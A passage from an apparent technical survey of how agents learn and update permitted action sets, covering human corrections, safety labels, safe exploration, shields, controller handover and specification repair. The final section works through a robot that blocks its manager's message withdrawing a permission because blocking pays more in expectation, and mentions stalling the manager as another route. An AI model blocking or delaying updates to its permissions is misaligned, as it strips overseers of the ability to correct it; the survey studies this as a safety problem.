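corrections. In a test with a simulated pendulum, the initial region was a square of area 64 and the acceptable weights formed a disc of radius 0.02, for which the formula gives 16. (Xie and colleagues report 17.28, apparently because they left out the factor π in the disc's area.) With simulated corrections, the method needed 11.8 on average. A method that took the size of each correction literally needed 240. Picking weights at random from the remaining region took 11.9, so choosing the centre gives a guarantee and more consistent results but hardly improves the average. In a second test, a robot arm with five weights to learn needed 25 to 30 corrections, against a bound of 69.

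The bound requires the initial region to contain acceptable weights. If it doesn't, the remaining region shrinks towards the edge of the initial one. The algorithm therefore reports that the initial region was probably wrong if its final weights lie very close to that edge. When Xie and colleagues gave the pendulum a region that excluded the true weights, the algorithm stopped after seven corrections with its weights near the edge. The theory still assumes that some weights, inside the region or outside it, describe what the person wants. This assumption fails if, for example, spills also depend on whether the floor is wet and the designer has included no feature for that.

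Xie and colleagues' robot acts on a single candidate from the middle of the region of possible weights. The region only ever shrinks, but its centre can move in any direction, so the permitted set can grow or shrink. Because the robot relies on one candidate, it may do something unsafe while it is still learning, and the person then has to press an emergency stop. Bennett and colleagues' agent instead takes an action only if every remaining candidate labels it safe.

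Fifteen people tested the method in two simulation games and on a real robot arm. In the games, they taught a drone to fly through a gate and an arm to reach through a slot, in ten trials each. The real arm had to pour water into a sink while moving past it, in five trials per person. A trial failed if the person gave up or used all the corrections allowed, which was 25 in the games and 15 with the real arm.

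| Task | Success rate | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|
| Drone through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm through a slot | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water | 84.0% | 6.9 |

Most failures came from wrong corrections. In one drone trial, the person signalled "up" by mistake at the start and could not undo the error later, because once a cut has removed the right weights, no later intersection can bring them back. Xie and colleagues suggest loosening each cut by a margin or filtering out suspicious corrections, but have not tested either.

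The drone also learned the constraint accurately only near the top edge of the gate, because all its targets were above the gate and people corrected it mostly there. It would fail if somebody placed a target below the gate.

### Labels on stretches of behaviour

Evaluators who label recordings don't have to react while the agent is moving. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), an evaluator watches a complete run between rounds of training and labels each segment of k steps, marking it unsafe if it contains any unsafe step. The algorithm uses these labels to infer a cost of 0 or 1 for each action in each state, then trains the policy to stay within a cost budget, as in a constrained MDP. In seven of the 11 benchmark tasks the budget is zero, so the inferred costs act as a permitted action set.

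An "unsafe" label does not show which step was at fault. The obvious way to find out is to estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply these probabilities to predict the label of the segment. For a segment of 1,000 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe, however, the product is about 0.00004. Chirra and colleagues found that training on such products was unstable. Their algorithm instead gives every step the label of its segment. Let n_safe(s, a) and n_unsafe(s, a) be the number of times that action a in state s has occurred in segments with each label. With enough data, the inferred permitted set is

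A_k(s) = {a : n_safe(s, a) ≥ n_unsafe(s, a)}.

If the labels are correct, an unsafe action never appears in a safe segment, so this rule always forbids it once it appears in the data. The rule may also forbid harmless actions. Suppose the office robot sometimes pauses outside the laboratory door to let somebody pass. If it then enters the laboratory in seven of the ten segments that contain a pause, the rule forbids pausing there. Shorter segments make this less likely, but only labels on single steps prevent it.

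The ideal rule therefore errs only on the side of caution, so a policy that stays within the budget under the inferred costs also does so under the true ones. In practice, this does not always hold, because a neural network estimates the costs and the policy is learned only approximately. In one zero-budget task, the trained agent violated the constraint in 1.9% of steps. In seven of the 11 tasks, the method reached roughly 80% of the performance of the best run of a standard algorithm given the true costs.

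To save time, the algorithm shows the evaluator only runs that contain enough *novel* states, those unlike any in the runs already labelled. It compares states by multiplying each one by a fixed random matrix and keeping only the signs of the results. Similar states usually produce the same string of signs, so the algorithm can look up whether it has seen that string before. It makes fewer queries as the agent encounters fewer novel states. The test ignores actions, however, so a new action in a familiar state does not make a run novel.

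Chirra and colleagues compared selecting runs by novelty with selecting them at random and with selecting those where the cost model's predictions were least certain. Novelty gave the best results when each method used about 2,000 queries. Across the benchmark and driving tasks, the evaluator labelled between about 650 and 7,900 runs per task, while two competing methods received feedback on every run, which meant on the order of 10,000 runs.

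These counts understate the work in the harder tasks. The obstacle and driving tasks used single-step segments, so one obstacle task that needed 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps required almost eight million labels. A script with access to the true costs supplied all the labels. People could more realistically label the tasks with one label per run, which needed roughly 650 to 4,200 labels each.

An inferred cost function can also transfer to a different robot. Chirra and colleagues used the costs they had learned with a simple point-shaped robot to train a four-legged one from scratch, with no new feedback. The cost function depended only on the surroundings because they had left the first robot's speed and acceleration out of its inputs.

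| Task | Measure | Trained with true costs | Trained with transferred costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | return | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Circle | steps in violation | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal | return | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Goal | total cost (budget 40) | 40.9 | 37.3 |

The second robot was somewhat safer with the transferred costs but earned less reward, as expected when costs err on the side of caution. Each result averages only three training runs. The transfer also works only for rules about the surroundings. A speed limit that depends on how quickly a robot can brake, for example, would have to change with the robot.

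### Labels without a separate cost model

In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) argue that over long tasks, errors in a learned cost model accumulate and harm the policy that relies on it. Their method, PreSa, trains the policy directly on recorded segments. Each segment has a safety label y (+1 for safe, −1 for unsafe), and people have also judged which segment in a pair does the task better.

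PreSa starts with a reference policy π_ref that imitates the recordings. It gives a segment σ the score

ψ(σ) = β Σ γ^t ln[π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)],

which is high if the new policy π makes the actions in the segment more likely than π_ref does. The parameter β sets the scale. If z is the average score over all segments, the policy's estimated probability of the correct safety label is

p(σ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y(ψ(σ) − z))).

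A safe segment that scores 2 above the average gets 0.88, and an unsafe one with the same score gets 0.12. Training fits the policy to the pairwise preferences while requiring p(σ) to average at least δ over the data.

Gong and colleagues first define a policy as acceptable if p(σ) ≥ δ for every segment σ. But the condition they use in training applies only to the average, as does the budget of a constrained MDP. With δ = 0.95, a policy could satisfy this condition with p = 0.99 on 96% of the segments and p = 0.01 on the remaining 4%, which may be the most dangerous.

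Gong and colleagues list results for 17 representative simulated tasks, in which a method counts as safe if its cost stays below a set limit. PreSa was safe in 14 of them. A competing method that learns separate reward and cost models was safe in only four, although it earned higher average rewards in all three groups of tasks. Raising δ made PreSa safer. In a drone task, raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 times the limit, while the normalised reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54.

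Labels for those tests came from recorded costs, but Gong and colleagues also trained PreSa on human labels for two simulated driving tasks. Human evaluators, who did not know which method had produced each run, judged 85% of PreSa's runs safe on average, compared with 63% for the method with separate models.

Leaving out the cost model also has a drawback when permissions change. PreSa never produces a list of permitted actions or a cost function that could be used to derive one, so a shield cannot enforce its result and a robot with different controls cannot reuse it. If a person changes their mind about a single action, the developers have to relabel the affected segments and retrain the policy.

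### Observations that extend a safe set

An agent can also extend its permitted set without human feedback if it can measure how safe its surroundings are. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents an algorithm for this called SafeMDP. The agent may only visit states whose safety value r(s) is at least h, but it doesn't know these values in advance. It knows where each action leads, and it starts in a small set of states known to be safe.

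The agent models r as a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which nearby states tend to have similar values. After t measurements, the model gives each state an estimate μ_t(s) and a standard deviation σ_t(s). From these the agent computes a confidence interval, μ_t(s) ± √β_t σ_t(s), where β_t sets its width. The agent keeps only the part of each new interval that overlaps with all earlier ones. Let l_t(s) be the lower end of what remains, and assume that r changes by at most L per unit of distance d. A state s then passes the safety test if some state s′ already in the safe set satisfies

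l_t(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h.

For example, suppose the floor's grip must be at least 0.5 and changes by at most 0.05 per metre. If the grip at the robot's position is, with high confidence, at least 0.62, every tile within 2.4 metres meets the 0.5 minimum.

A state can enter the safe set only if it passes the test, the agent can reach it in one step from the current safe set, and the agent can get back to that set through states that pass the test. This excludes a crater whose floor is level but whose walls are too steep to climb. The deletion procedure described earlier would let a robot get stuck in such a crater, because it only ensures that the agent always has some permitted action. To cover rules about actions, the algorithm adds an intermediate state for each action and applies the same tests to it.

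In each round, the agent considers the safe states where a favourable measurement would expand the safe set. It takes a safe route to the one with the widest confidence interval and measures there. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually finds every state it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The safe set never shrinks, because the lower limits l_t(s) never fall.

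The experiment used height data from an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, with a steep hill in one corner and a crater in another. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and the algorithm aimed to keep it below 25°. In 525 rounds, it explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. The rover soon got stuck when the algorithm didn't require a way back, and it drove over the edge of the crater when slopes were left out of account. A version that measured wherever uncertainty was highest, whether or not this could extend the set, stayed safe but explored much less.

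The theorem does not guarantee the rover's safety in this test. For a 5% chance of error over 525 measurements, its formula for β_t gives intervals that extend hundreds of standard deviations in each direction, which is too wide for any rover to explore. Turchetta and colleagues used about 1.4 standard deviations. Under their model, the true value falls below the lower limit of such an interval about 8% of the time. They also used each new interval without intersecting it with earlier ones, so the safe set could shrink.

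### Tightening the set when conditions change

A set that never shrinks makes sense only if the surroundings stay the same. If it rains on the ramp, the robot's old measurements of grip may be dangerously wrong. Two methods from 2026 forecast change and tighten the permitted set in advance. Both use a simulated car merging onto a motorway while the traffic's density and aggressiveness and the car's sensor noise vary.

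The first, LILAC+, comes from *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*. An action must pass three tests. One sets minimum gaps and times to collision that suit the current and forecast traffic. Another makes these stricter if conditions seem likely to change faster than the agent can adapt. The last gives each step a share of what remains of a safety budget. If B_t is the remaining budget and N_t the number of steps left, the cost of the next action may be at most about

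τ_t = (B_t / N_t) / (1 + αR_t + β max(0, D_t/C − 1)).

Here R_t is the forecast risk, D_t is how fast the agent will need to adapt, and C is how fast it can adapt. The designer chooses the weights α and β. With a budget of 2 and ten steps left, the limit is 0.2 in calm traffic. If αR_t rises to 1, the limit falls to 0.1. If D_t is also 50% above C and β = 2, the limit falls to 0.067.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
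|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119.5 |
| LILAC+ | 1.6 | 109.7 |

Fixed constraints account for most of the improvement. LILAC+ removed about two thirds of the remaining violations and reduced the reward by another 8%. The task was easier than it would be on a road because the program read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to estimate them, and the method's guarantee depends on that estimate being accurate. The guarantee also requires at least one action to pass all three tests, or a safe fallback to exist.

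Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, develops the comparison between D_t and C into a method of its own, called ASASC-NS. A neural network summarises recent driving as a point in an abstract space, and a second network predicts where that point will be ten updates later. D_t is now the distance between the two points. C comes from earlier training runs and is a cautious estimate of how large a shift the agent can recover from within a set time. The permitted actions are those with a predicted cost of at most

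τ_t = τ_0 − λ max(0, D_t/C − 1).

With τ_0 = 0.3 and λ = 0.2, a forecast shift 50% larger than C lowers the limit to 0.2. Once the forecast stabilizes, the limit returns to 0.3 and the removed actions become available again without anyone approving them.

The method can use the same signal to block actions with a shield, penalise risky actions during learning, or do both. Tomashevskiy tested each version over ten training runs. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation.

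| Version | First 1,000 steps after a change | Steps 3,000–5,000 after a change | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.90 | 6.98 | 8.40 |
| Penalty only | 5.60 | 5.98 | 4.15 |
| Shield only | 5.10 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Both | 4.40 | 4.02 | 5.35 |

The shield alone did best on two of the three measures. The combined version did best on the first, but their confidence intervals overlap. The traffic in this test changed with probability 1/2 at every step, so the first 1,000 steps after one change contain about 500 others. We can therefore learn little from the first two columns about how the agent recovers from a single change, although Tomashevskiy interprets the first measure as safety just after a change. Tomashevskiy reports no task rewards, so it is unclear how much driving performance the car lost.

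### Which mistakes correct themselves

Any of these methods can wrongly permit or wrongly forbid an action. An agent that wrongly believes an action is permitted may take it, and somebody can then see the result and correct the rule. But the action may cause harm before anyone corrects the rule, and rare harm can stay hidden for a long time. If a shortcut causes an accident on 1% of trips, there is a 61% chance that the first 50 trips have no accident.

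An agent that wrongly believes an action is forbidden avoids it, and so collects no evidence of the mistake. If the office robot infers from a bad label that it may not use the laboratory, it loses 4 units of reward on every delivery, with no sign of the error in its records. When Chirra and colleagues kept only the feedback from about the last two rounds of training, their agent became overly cautious. They suspect that it forgot which places were safe, began to avoid some of them, and then received no feedback there. Selecting novel runs can't solve this problem, because the algorithm chooses only among runs that the agent has produced. Asking a person directly can, because the person can say whether an action is safe without the agent having to try it.

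How long a mistake lasts also depends on the update rule. SafeMDP, as the theory describes it, cannot remove a state it has wrongly added, and Xie and colleagues' robot cannot recover weights it has wrongly ruled out. LILAC+ and ASASC-NS restore actions when the forecast improves, so a false alarm reduces reward for a short time. But if they miss a real change, they leave dangerous actions permitted. PreSa learns from a fixed set of recordings, so both kinds of mistake remain until somebody collects new labels.

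Even careful feedback can mislead an agent if its update rule relies on a wrong assumption about what the feedback means. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that whether people praised or criticised a decision depended partly on how the learner was behaving at the time. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats feedback as an estimate of an action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what the agent currently tends to do.

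For a single delivery, the advantage of the hallway is 6 minus the robot's current average reward. If the robot has been waiting in the mail room and earning nothing, the hallway has an advantage of +6, and the person praises it. If the robot is allowed to use the laboratory and usually does, for a reward of 10, the hallway has an advantage of −4, and the person criticises it. An update rule that treats criticism as evidence that an action is unsafe would then forbid the hallway, although it is as safe as before. It is more dangerous to treat praise as evidence that an action is safe. A person may praise a robot for only brushing against a door frame that it used to crash into, and the rule may then permit brushing against door frames.

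Relative feedback works better as a correction than as a stored label. "Slower" means slower than the robot is moving now, and Xie and colleagues' update rule evaluates each correction at the plan the robot was following when the correction arrived. A stored label doesn't record what the agent was doing when the person gave it, and deleting old labels to avoid this problem can produce the excessive caution that Chirra and colleagues observed. Their instruction is to call a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe step. This is an absolute judgement, so the labels should depend less on how well the agent was performing at the time. But their evaluator was a script, so the experiments don't show whether people would apply the instruction consistently as the agent improves.

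## What happens when the set changes while the agent is acting?

Suppose the office robot is carrying a parcel through the laboratory when the manager withdraws permission to move there. The robot may not drive on to the far door or turn back, so it can only wait where it is. If the new rule forbids being in the laboratory at all, waiting is forbidden too. A_(k+1)(laboratory) is then empty, and the robot cannot comply even though it has obeyed every rule so far.

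The shields described earlier, which enforce a fixed requirement, cannot prevent this. They keep the agent out of states that have no permitted action, but the robot had several permitted actions when it entered the laboratory. It needs a *safe handover*, a change from one permitted set to the next that leaves it in a state from which it can comply with the new set.

### Rules that conflict only in combination

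A new rule can strand an agent even if that rule alone would always leave it a permitted action. Suppose a one-way passage leads from the mail room to a junction where the robot cannot stop or turn round. It must go either left through the laboratory or right through the storeroom. If one of these rooms is closed, the robot can go through the other, but if both are closed, it has no permitted action. If the laboratory manager and the storekeeper each check only their own rule, neither will find the problem.

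A conflict can also develop over time. Parwana and Panagou (2022), in *Recursive Feasibility Guided Optimal Parameter Adaptation of Differential Convex Optimization Policies*, describe a car travelling between two other vehicles, the rear one faster than the front one. At time t the rear vehicle is at position t and the front one is at 1 + ct, where c is below 1, and the car must stay between them. It could satisfy either limit alone forever, but it cannot satisfy both after the gap closes at t = 1/(1 − c), which is about 3.33 for c = 0.7.

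The controller may run out of permitted speeds even earlier. Many controllers use a *control barrier function* (CBF), which measures the margin to a limit, and let that margin shrink at a rate of at most a times its size, where a is a constant. If both margins use the same a, the two conditions together require the gap to shrink at a rate of at most a times its width, but it shrinks at the rate 1 − c. With a = 1 and c = 0.7, no speed meets both conditions once the gap is narrower than 0.3, which happens at t = 2.33. Parwana and Panagou simulate the controller ahead of time and adjust these multipliers so that it runs out of permitted actions later.

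### Dynamic shields

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, deal with requirements that can occur in any combination. Their *dynamic shield* works in three steps:

1. Before deployment, compute a separate controller for each possible requirement, which lists the permitted actions in each state. It must be nonblocking and maximally permissive.
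2. At run time, take the controllers for the requirements now in force and keep only the actions that all of them permit.
3. Remove any dead ends with the deletion procedure described earlier.

At the junction, the controller for the laboratory rule permits only "right", and the controller for the storeroom rule permits only "left". Both permit the passage to the junction. After step 2, no action is permitted at the junction, but the passage is still permitted. Step 3 forbids the passage, so the robot in the mail room can only wait or take the hallway.

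Corsi and colleagues prove that this gives the same permitted sets as a new calculation for the combined requirement. Any nonblocking restriction that is safe for both rules is also safe for each one, so both controllers from step 1 permit all its actions. This argument holds only if those controllers are maximally permissive. If one permitted only waiting in the mail room and the other only the hallway, the robot would have no common action there, although both actions are safe. For a robot that moves continuously, the controllers are maximally permissive only relative to the grid that approximates its movement.

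The experiments used a simulated car-like robot among obstacles. In the coarsest version, a 20 × 20 grid covered the robot's surroundings, and any cell could contain an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles would require computing 2^400 shields, while the dynamic shield needs only 400 controllers. On a personal computer, modelling the robot and computing the controllers took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest.

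The other alternative needs no such preparation but repeats the whole calculation after every change. The dynamic shield starts with most unsafe actions already removed, so it needs fewer rounds of deletion and checks fewer transitions in each. Across 70 random navigation tasks, it was almost always faster than recalculating from scratch, and up to five times faster with the finest grid.

It still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. The simulated robot chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would often have to slow down or wait for its shield.

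A dynamic shield handles new permissions as easily as withdrawals, because the system leaves the lifted requirement out of step 2. But designers must list all possible requirements in advance. Thuijsman and Reniers (2022), in *Transformational supervisor synthesis for evolving systems*, do not require this list. They identify which parts of the model were added or removed and use these changes to update the earlier result, which gives the same outcome as a new calculation. However, their method is for engineers revising a design, and they do not apply it to a system that is already running.

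### When a new shield can take over

A new shield is useful only if it covers the robot's current state. In the navigation experiments, the shield has information only about a square around the robot, so the known obstacles change as the robot moves. Corsi and colleagues therefore treat everything outside the visible square as unsafe. The shield permits an action only if the robot can afterwards stay inside that square and clear of known obstacles forever.

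After each step, the system computes a shield for the new surroundings. If this shield has a safe action for the robot's current state, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the system keeps using the old shield. Suppose the robot needs the whole visible square to turn round, and it moves to the right and sees an obstacle at the edge. The turn does not fit into the new square, so the new shield has no safe action. The old shield still has one, because it relies only on space that the robot had already seen to be clear.

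Corsi and colleagues prove that if the obstacles are stationary, every permitted action is safe and leaves at least one permitted action at the next step, whatever comes into view. The robots in the experiments never collided with anything, though some got stuck.

This proof does not cover a withdrawn permission, which is like an obstacle that appears on a floor the robot has already seen to be clear. The old shield still counts the laboratory as safe, so it would let the robot stay there or go further in. A shield could guard against this by treating every permission that somebody might withdraw as already withdrawn, but then the robot would never enter the laboratory.

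### Immediate, delayed and staged changes

Suppose the robot is three steps inside the laboratory when the manager withdraws permission to be there. Whether it can comply depends on when the new rule takes effect.

| Change | Permitted in the laboratory after the withdrawal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | nothing | no action complies |
| Delayed | everything the old rules allowed, until the robot is outside | the robot may finish its delivery first, or stay |
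| Staged | only steps towards the nearest exit | the robot is outside after three steps |

An immediate change is the simplest to define. In *Online Modifications for Event-based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), a user can modify a robot's requirements during a run, and the new version replaces the old one for the rest of the run. An immediate change is enough if the robot can satisfy the new requirements from wherever it is when they change. It is also the right choice when continuing under the old rules would do more harm than stopping.

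A staged change is two updates in this notation. The manager's notice triggers the first, after which A_(k+1)(laboratory) contains only the move towards the exit. When the robot observes that it has left, the second update removes the laboratory from the permitted sets.

In *Assured and correct dynamic update of controllers*, Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues (2016) developed a method that computes such a transition automatically, and implemented seven case studies. The engineer supplies the old and new requirements, a model of the environment, and a *transition requirement* that says what must hold during the change. An algorithm then searches for a controller that takes the system from its current state to one where the switch is correct. According to *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020), the resulting controller guarantees that the system progresses towards the update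 and that the update is safe.

*Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021) applies the method to drones and states the problem formally. The request to switch is an event that the controller cannot prevent or delay, so the new controller needs a starting point for every state in which the request might arrive. It must never block an event outside its control or reach a deadlock, and the system must eventually switch to the new requirements after a request.

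How the robot behaves during the change depends on the transition requirement the engineer chooses. A basic one is that, at all times, either the old or the new requirements must hold. This prevents a gap with no rules but lets the office robot finish its delivery under the old ones. To get the robot out sooner, the engineer could add that it must not move away from the nearest exit after the request. The word "eventually" doesn't set a deadline either, so the engineer must add one if the robot has to leave within a fixed number of steps, such as three.

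Sometimes no suitable controller exists. If the laboratory door locks behind the robot and only the far door opens from inside, a rule against going further into the laboratory leaves the robot no way out. The search for a controller then fails, so the engineer learns of the problem before the switch and can relax the transition requirement to let the robot leave by the far door.

*Live Synthesis* (2021) draws a related distinction between two earlier approaches to updating controllers. One switches to the new controller when the system reaches a safe state, so it relies on such a state existing. The other also proves that the system can reach that state. For the robot behind the locked door, the hallway is a safe state, but this helps only if the transition rules allow the robot to get there.

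### Keeping a way out ready

An agent can also prepare for a change by entering a place only after checking that it has a route out. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) presents a component that sits between a robot's planner and its controller. The component relies on a *backup set*, a region in which a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.

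Each time the planner proposes a new plan, gatekeeper builds candidate plans from it. Each candidate follows the proposal until a switch time t_s, then switches to a backup manoeuvre that reaches the backup set within T_B seconds. If a candidate stays within the known safe set until t_s + T_B, the robot commits to it. Otherwise, the robot continues with its last committed plan. Checking this limited period is enough to prove safety for all later time, because every candidate ends in the backup set.

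For the office robot, the backup set might be a parking bay in the hallway. The robot would then enter the laboratory only with a committed plan that ends in the bay. If the manager withdraws permission but lets the robot finish that plan, the robot already has a route for a staged change.

To choose among candidates, gatekeeper searches over only one number, t_s. A candidate is penalised only for the part after t_s, when it stops following the proposal. Agrawal and Panagou show that this penalty is an upper limit on how much worse the candidate is than the best possible plan. In a simulated formation flight, gatekeeper found close-to-optimal plans in 1% of the time a standard optimiser took.

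The method needs a model of how the robot moves, a backup set with its controller, and a safe committed plan at the start. The backup set must satisfy the constraints at all future times. If the manager closes the parking bay or forbids the route to it, the proof no longer applies.

Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, drop the requirement for a permanently safe place. Their robot revises its constraints at discrete sensing times t_k, and the set of safe states may grow or shrink each time. Let h_k be a function that is at least zero exactly in the states that the robot currently considers safe. The robot has a library of fallback policies, such as stopping, reversing or turning aside. It simulates each of them over the next T seconds and computes the smallest margin along the way:

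H_i(x) = min h_k(state after τ seconds under fallback i), for τ from 0 to T.

Each fallback with a positive margin defines a set of permitted controls through the same kind of CBF condition as in the car example. The method picks the fallback with the largest set and projects the control that the robot's ordinary policy proposes onto that set. If no fallback works, the robot applies the one with the largest H_i as a best effort, without a guarantee.

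Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which the library is guaranteed to contain a safe fallback. Suppose some policy would keep the robot at least 0.5 metres from every obstacle. At least one fallback is then safe if, for every path the robot could take, the library has a fallback that always stays less than 0.5 metres from that path. This guarantee covers only the next T seconds under the current constraints, so the next sensing update may leave the robot without a safe fallback.

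One of the simulations shows why stopping is not always safe. A delivery robot drives through a hospital corridor among 50 moving people as two or three stretchers approach at 3 m/s. The robot cannot pass the stretchers because they fill the corridor's usable width, and it cannot retreat indefinitely because its top speed is 2.85 m/s. It has to enter a side room, wait and continue. Kim and colleagues tested 100 cases, counting a run as a success if the robot reached its goal within 180 seconds without colliding or failing to find a permitted control.

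| Method | Fallbacks | Success | Collision or no permitted control | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Library CBF | library, including side rooms | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Same library, smallest change to the proposed control | library, including side rooms | 1% | 96% | 3% |
| gatekeeper | retrace the route | 14% | 86% | 0% |

The comparison with gatekeeper depends heavily on the fallbacks, because gatekeeper could only make the robot retrace its route, not enter a room. The version in the middle row is a more informative comparison, because it has the same library as the full method but picks the fallback that changes the proposed control least. It almost always failed. Kim and colleagues observe that this rule can favour more restrictive constraints, which leave the robot little freedom when conditions change. The full method took about 8 milliseconds per decision, so computing time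 was not an obstacle.

Policy Library CBF still needs a model of the robot's movement and a way to produce suitable fallbacks. Its rule for generating policies that enter rooms along a corridor relied on prior knowledge that those rooms could serve as refuges. The safe set must also allow for sensor errors, but the method leaves that to other parts of the system.

### Adding goals during a run

The changes so far concern what an agent must avoid. People may also give it new goals, such as returning to a charger regularly, and the agent must not take an action that makes such a goal impossible. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) represents both kinds of requirement with *strategy templates*. A template lists actions the agent must never take, actions it must eventually stop taking, and groups of actions called *live groups*. If the agent keeps returning to the states where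 a live group applies, it must keep taking some action from that group.

A template describes many acceptable policies, so a shield can enforce it while changing the agent's policy only gradually. The shield masks forbidden actions. For a live group, it counts the visits since the agent last took one of the group's actions, multiplies the count by an adjustable parameter γ, and adds the result to those actions' probabilities before rescaling.

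Suppose the office robot's policy waits in the mail room with probability 0.9 and takes the hallway, which leads to the charger, with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.1, four visits without taking the hallway raise its weight to 0.5, so its probability after rescaling is 0.5/1.4, or 36%. The shield also removes any action whose rescaled probability is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot has to take the hallway after at most 170 visits, or 17 if γ = 1. The operator can raise γ during the run, for example when the battery is low.

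When a new goal arrives, the system computes a template for it and combines it with the existing template, resolving any conflicts. If an action becomes permanently unavailable, for example because a motor has failed, the system marks it as forbidden and resolves conflicts in the same way. It could treat a withdrawn permission like this too.

The combined template works only if the agent is in the *combined winning region* at the time of the update, meaning it can still satisfy all the requirements together from its current state. The robot in the closed laboratory is not in that region. Anand and colleagues argue that new goals rarely cause this problem, because most robots can retrace their steps and so reach any relevant place from any safe one.

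In tests on 383 small grid worlds, the method made the robot visit its goal region much more often than simply adding randomness to the policy did, for a similar average reward. Some tests added goals during a run, but the new goals never reduced the winning region, so the tests don't show what happens when an update leaves the agent outside it. Like the deletion procedure, the method requires knowing only which states each action can lead to.

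### Repairing rules that the agent can no longer satisfy

If no action satisfies all the rules, someone or something has to change a rule. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) automate the rule change in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. They use GR(1), a logical format in which a specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must provide as long as those assumptions hold.

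Their main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water rises too high, and it must be off after a sensor detects methane, since running it could cause an explosion. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. If both occur, the guarantees require the pump to be on and off at the same time, so the permitted set is empty.

A monitor detects that an assumption has failed and pauses the agent. The repair procedure then weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. If the system can still provide all its guarantees, the procedure computes a new shield. Otherwise, it finds a way the environment could force a violation and weakens the guarantees based on what it finds. In the mine, the pump now has to run after high water only if there was no methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is achievable and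 that the agent has a permitted action in its current state.

The agents trained in a simulated mine where the original assumption held and were tested where that assumption could fail. An agent succeeds if it meets the repaired guarantees, and rewards closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Success in the test | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller for the original rules | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller for the repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |
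| Learning agent without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent with a fixed shield | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with the adaptive shield | 100% | −765 |

The fixed shield in the table enforces both original guarantees where it can and allows the agent's action where they conflict. By comparison, the adaptive shield reduced the agent's reward only slightly. Two methods that train an agent to stay within a cost budget met the constraints throughout training but succeeded in only about 1% of the test.

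In the other experiment, an agent controls a submarine in the video game Seaquest. The designers assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test, consumption doubles once the supply falls to 48 units. The procedure keeps the guarantee that the submarine never runs out of oxygen and drops the goals of reaching divers at depths that are no longer safe. The submarine never ran out with the adaptive shield, while a shield for the original rules failed every time.

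However, the change came while the submarine still had enough oxygen to surface from any depth. The maximum depth is 92 and the submarine rises 4 units per step, so it needs at most 23 steps to surface. At the doubled rate, that takes 46 units of oxygen, and it has 48 left. If consumption had doubled with 40 units left and the submarine at the bottom, no action could have brought it to the surface in time. The procedure could then have produced an achievable specification only by weakening the oxygen guarantee.

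The designers must express the original assumptions and guarantees using a finite set of conditions, and the monitor must detect violations as they happen. It cannot detect violations of every kind of assumption. For example, the guarantee that high water will always clear eventually depends on methane also clearing from time to time. No finite period of observation can prove that methane will never clear, so the monitor can only issue a warning after a long wait. It must also be safe to pause the agent during a repair. In a real mine, the water might keep rising during the pause, and Georgescu and colleagues note that repairs can be slow for large specifications.

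The procedure can only weaken guarantees, so it does not restore the submarine's dropped goals if oxygen consumption returns to normal. It also needs a reason to weaken one guarantee rather than another, because the contradiction between two rules does not determine which one to weaken. In the mine, allowing the pump to run despite methane would also have removed the contradiction. Georgescu and colleagues weakened the rule about high water instead because they considered an explosion the greater danger.

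## Will an agent accept changes to what it may do?

In the cases discussed so far, every change in the rules has reached the agent. But an agent that can predict a change may also be able to prevent it, and may receive more reward by doing so.

### When blocking an update pays

Suppose the office robot has permission to use the laboratory, and the manager will withdraw it with probability p before the robot sets out. The robot can block the manager's message, which reduces its reward by 1. Its expected reward is 10(1 − p) + 6p = 10 − 4p if it leaves the channel alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it blocks the message. Blocking gives the higher expected reward whenever p exceeds 0.25. At p = 0.5, for example, the robot expects 9 from blocking and 8 from leaving the channel alone.

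If the robot blocks messages so that no update occurs, the laboratory stays in its permitted set, and the robot complies at every step unless a rule forbids the blocking. The manager could add such a rule, but the robot might then find another way to delay the decision, such as keeping the manager busy.

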